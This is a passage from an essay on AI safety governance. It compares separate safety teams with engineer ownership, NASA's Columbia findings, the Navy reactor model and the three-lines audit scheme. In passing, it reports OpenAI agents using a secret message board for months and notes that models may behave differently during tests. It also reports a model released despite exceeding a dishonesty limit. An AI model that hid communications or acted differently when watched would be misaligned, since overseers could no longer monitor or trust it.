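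The Next Web made the stronger argument that under OpenAI's old structure, regulators, reporters and the company's staff could point to the team responsible for judging whether a model had become too dangerous. A clear owner is especially useful when a risk crosses fields, as the Hugging Face attack did. But naming one takes little effort, and a company can do it under any structure. Magic gave the job to its engineering team in a few sentences, while Google DeepMind has specialists and councils but no clear owner.

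The best argument for a separate team is that testers need to be free to report bad news. Without one, an engineer who finds a dangerous ability may have to tell a manager who has promised to launch within days and who decides the engineer's next promotion. A tester with a different manager risks less by reporting the finding.

Separation reduces this pressure but can't remove it, because everyone in the company eventually answers to the same chief executive. Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him over his safety complaints while it still had a safety team. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Mint. These are individual accounts, and Kim's is an untested legal claim.

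### The case against

Critics of separate teams worry that the rest of the company will record the team's warnings without acting on them. Companies have acted on the clearest bad results. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI slowed work on Astra. Much less is publicly known about how companies handle ambiguous warnings, which are easier to ignore.

Engineers may also feel less responsible for safety if another department handles it. This is plausible, but none of the company cases shows it happening. OpenAI's agents used a secret message board for months while the Preparedness team existed, and the engineers running those agents were well placed to notice. There is no evidence that they failed to look because they thought it was Preparedness's job.

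The criticism that a safety team can exist only for show is better supported. xAI's team could not enforce the dishonesty limit it had helped write, and OpenAI's chief executive can override the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute recommended removing that power, which would increase the group's influence more than hiring another twenty testers.

A separate team is useful when it has time and authority. With neither, it mostly makes the company's organisation chart look better. An engineering team with a named owner and a protected schedule could test better than a safety department that has neither, but it would still find it harder to report a result that threatened its own product.

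### What NASA's safety offices lacked

An older and much better documented case comes from spaceflight. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examined why NASA, which had seen the strike on video, decided it was not a danger.

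NASA had several safety offices. After the Challenger shuttle disaster in 1986, an official inquiry recommended an independent one with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office within months but gave it no direct authority, and the programmes and space centres still paid for safety work across the agency. Shuttle managers bought safety services from the centres, so the programmes sustained, in the Board's words, "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them".

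The Board also found one official at the Johnson Space Center who had safety duties for the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at the same time. Before a launch, he was expected to independently assess his own activities.

Making safety everyone's job did not work at NASA either. The agency told the Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the Board concluded that this did not reflect reality. The engineers who assessed the foam strike had the right expertise, but their brief was vague and they had little direct contact with the managers running the mission, who saw no need for photographs of the damaged shuttle in orbit.

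The Board wanted NASA to set up an independent technical authority and an independent safety programme. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A harsh critique of NASA's culture*, headquarters would fund both directly, not through the shuttle budget. They would check that a vehicle was ready for launch, decide which glitches needed attention, and be the only ones who could waive a requirement.

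A power like that would have been useful at several AI companies. With it, xAI would have needed someone outside the product side to approve releasing Grok Code Fast 1 even though it exceeded the dishonesty limit, and that person could have recorded the reason. Anthropic could have sent its new wording for the CB-2 threshold to a similar person before the close decision on Mythos 5.

The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, one of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's models for NASA, fits neither side of the argument about safety teams. The engineers who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, rather than leaving it to a separate office that watches them. Managers in charge of cost and schedule have no authority over those requirements, and the Board listed this separation among the main characteristics that NASA should adopt. Musk's view that engineers should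 be responsible for safety is compatible with this, as long as the person responsible for the deadline can't waive the requirements.

The Navy had accumulated 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets before US Air Force launches. Launches with these checks failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. These figures have the same weakness as the AI ratings. The Air Force may also have chosen more reliable rockets or spent more on each one, so the checks may explain only part of the difference.

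The Board also found that NASA's frequent reorganisations had reduced the safety budget and sent employees conflicting messages. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff at OpenAI. Even a sensible new structure has a drawback if people must keep relearning whom to call about a bad result.

### Where spaceflight is a poor guide

NASA had many written requirements for an independent authority to control. Its list of critical items alone tracked 5,396 shuttle hazards. AI developers have far fewer rules, and most are vague. Every company in SaferAI's study scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. An officer with the sole power to waive a rule has little to do if the rule only forbids a "material" increase in risk, because a manager can always argue that the increase isn't material. The company would have to write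 firmer limits before it could usefully appoint someone to enforce them.

A model's safeguards also have to withstand people who search for weaknesses and share the ones they find, whereas foam hits a shuttle's wing by chance. The model itself may also behave differently during a test. A launch authority can rely on a shuttle's physical properties staying much the same from approval until take-off, but an authority that approves a model has to keep checking it after release.

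An AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a less careful rival within weeks, a risk NASA didn't face when it grounded the shuttle. This stronger pressure to launch makes independence more important but also harder to maintain, because the chief executive who funds the independent authority feels it too.

Another difference is that AI developers that keep their weights private can still correct a mistake after launch, while shuttle managers had few options once Columbia was in orbit. Open-weight developers are closer to the shuttle managers' position, so they have a stronger reason to want someone independent at the final review.

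Finally, astronauts know they are taking a risk, whereas the people a weapon might harm have not agreed to one, and most will never have heard of the company that released the model.

### Three lines of defence

A small developer can't afford anything like the Navy's reactor programme, but it could use a simpler scheme from ordinary business. The Institute of Internal Auditors promotes a model that divides a company's responsibility for risk into three "lines". *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes the lines in a company that provides AI. The first is the department that builds and runs the system, the second is a risk management department that checks the builders, and the third is internal auditors who independently check both.

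At the crop-circle developer, an engineer would run the fifty questions and fix the filter. A surveyor who reports to the operations director would decide whether the questions were hard enough and whether a score of 39 was acceptable. An auditor would then check whether the engineer ran all fifty questions and whether anybody overruled the surveyor, and report the findings to the board.

Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He observed that most big technology companies already had internal auditors, who often neglected the risks AI posed to society, while medium-sized research laboratories usually had none. He didn't think a big company needed a new department for this. It could form a small group within its existing audit team, or give the job to one or two of the auditors. They could check whether the company had followed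 its own rules, or do a more open-ended search for risks it had missed. An auditor who did an open-ended search and knew something about surveying might notice that the fifty questions were too easy.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett explained that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report. Most developers don't appear to have committed to internal audit in writing, since seven of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study scored zero on it.

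The model makes the flaws in some existing arrangements easier to see. xAI's risk owners audit their own work, and Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk reports to the executive who leads model development. The EU's Code of Practice avoids these problems by separating the monitoring role from research and products.

The argument for the three lines model rests mostly on experience in other industries, and nobody has shown that it improves tests for hazardous knowledge. Schuett also warned that companies often implement it badly. When Columbia launched, NASA had programme managers, safety offices and an outside advisory panel, a fairly complete set of checks on paper, but the official at Johnson was still reviewing his own work.
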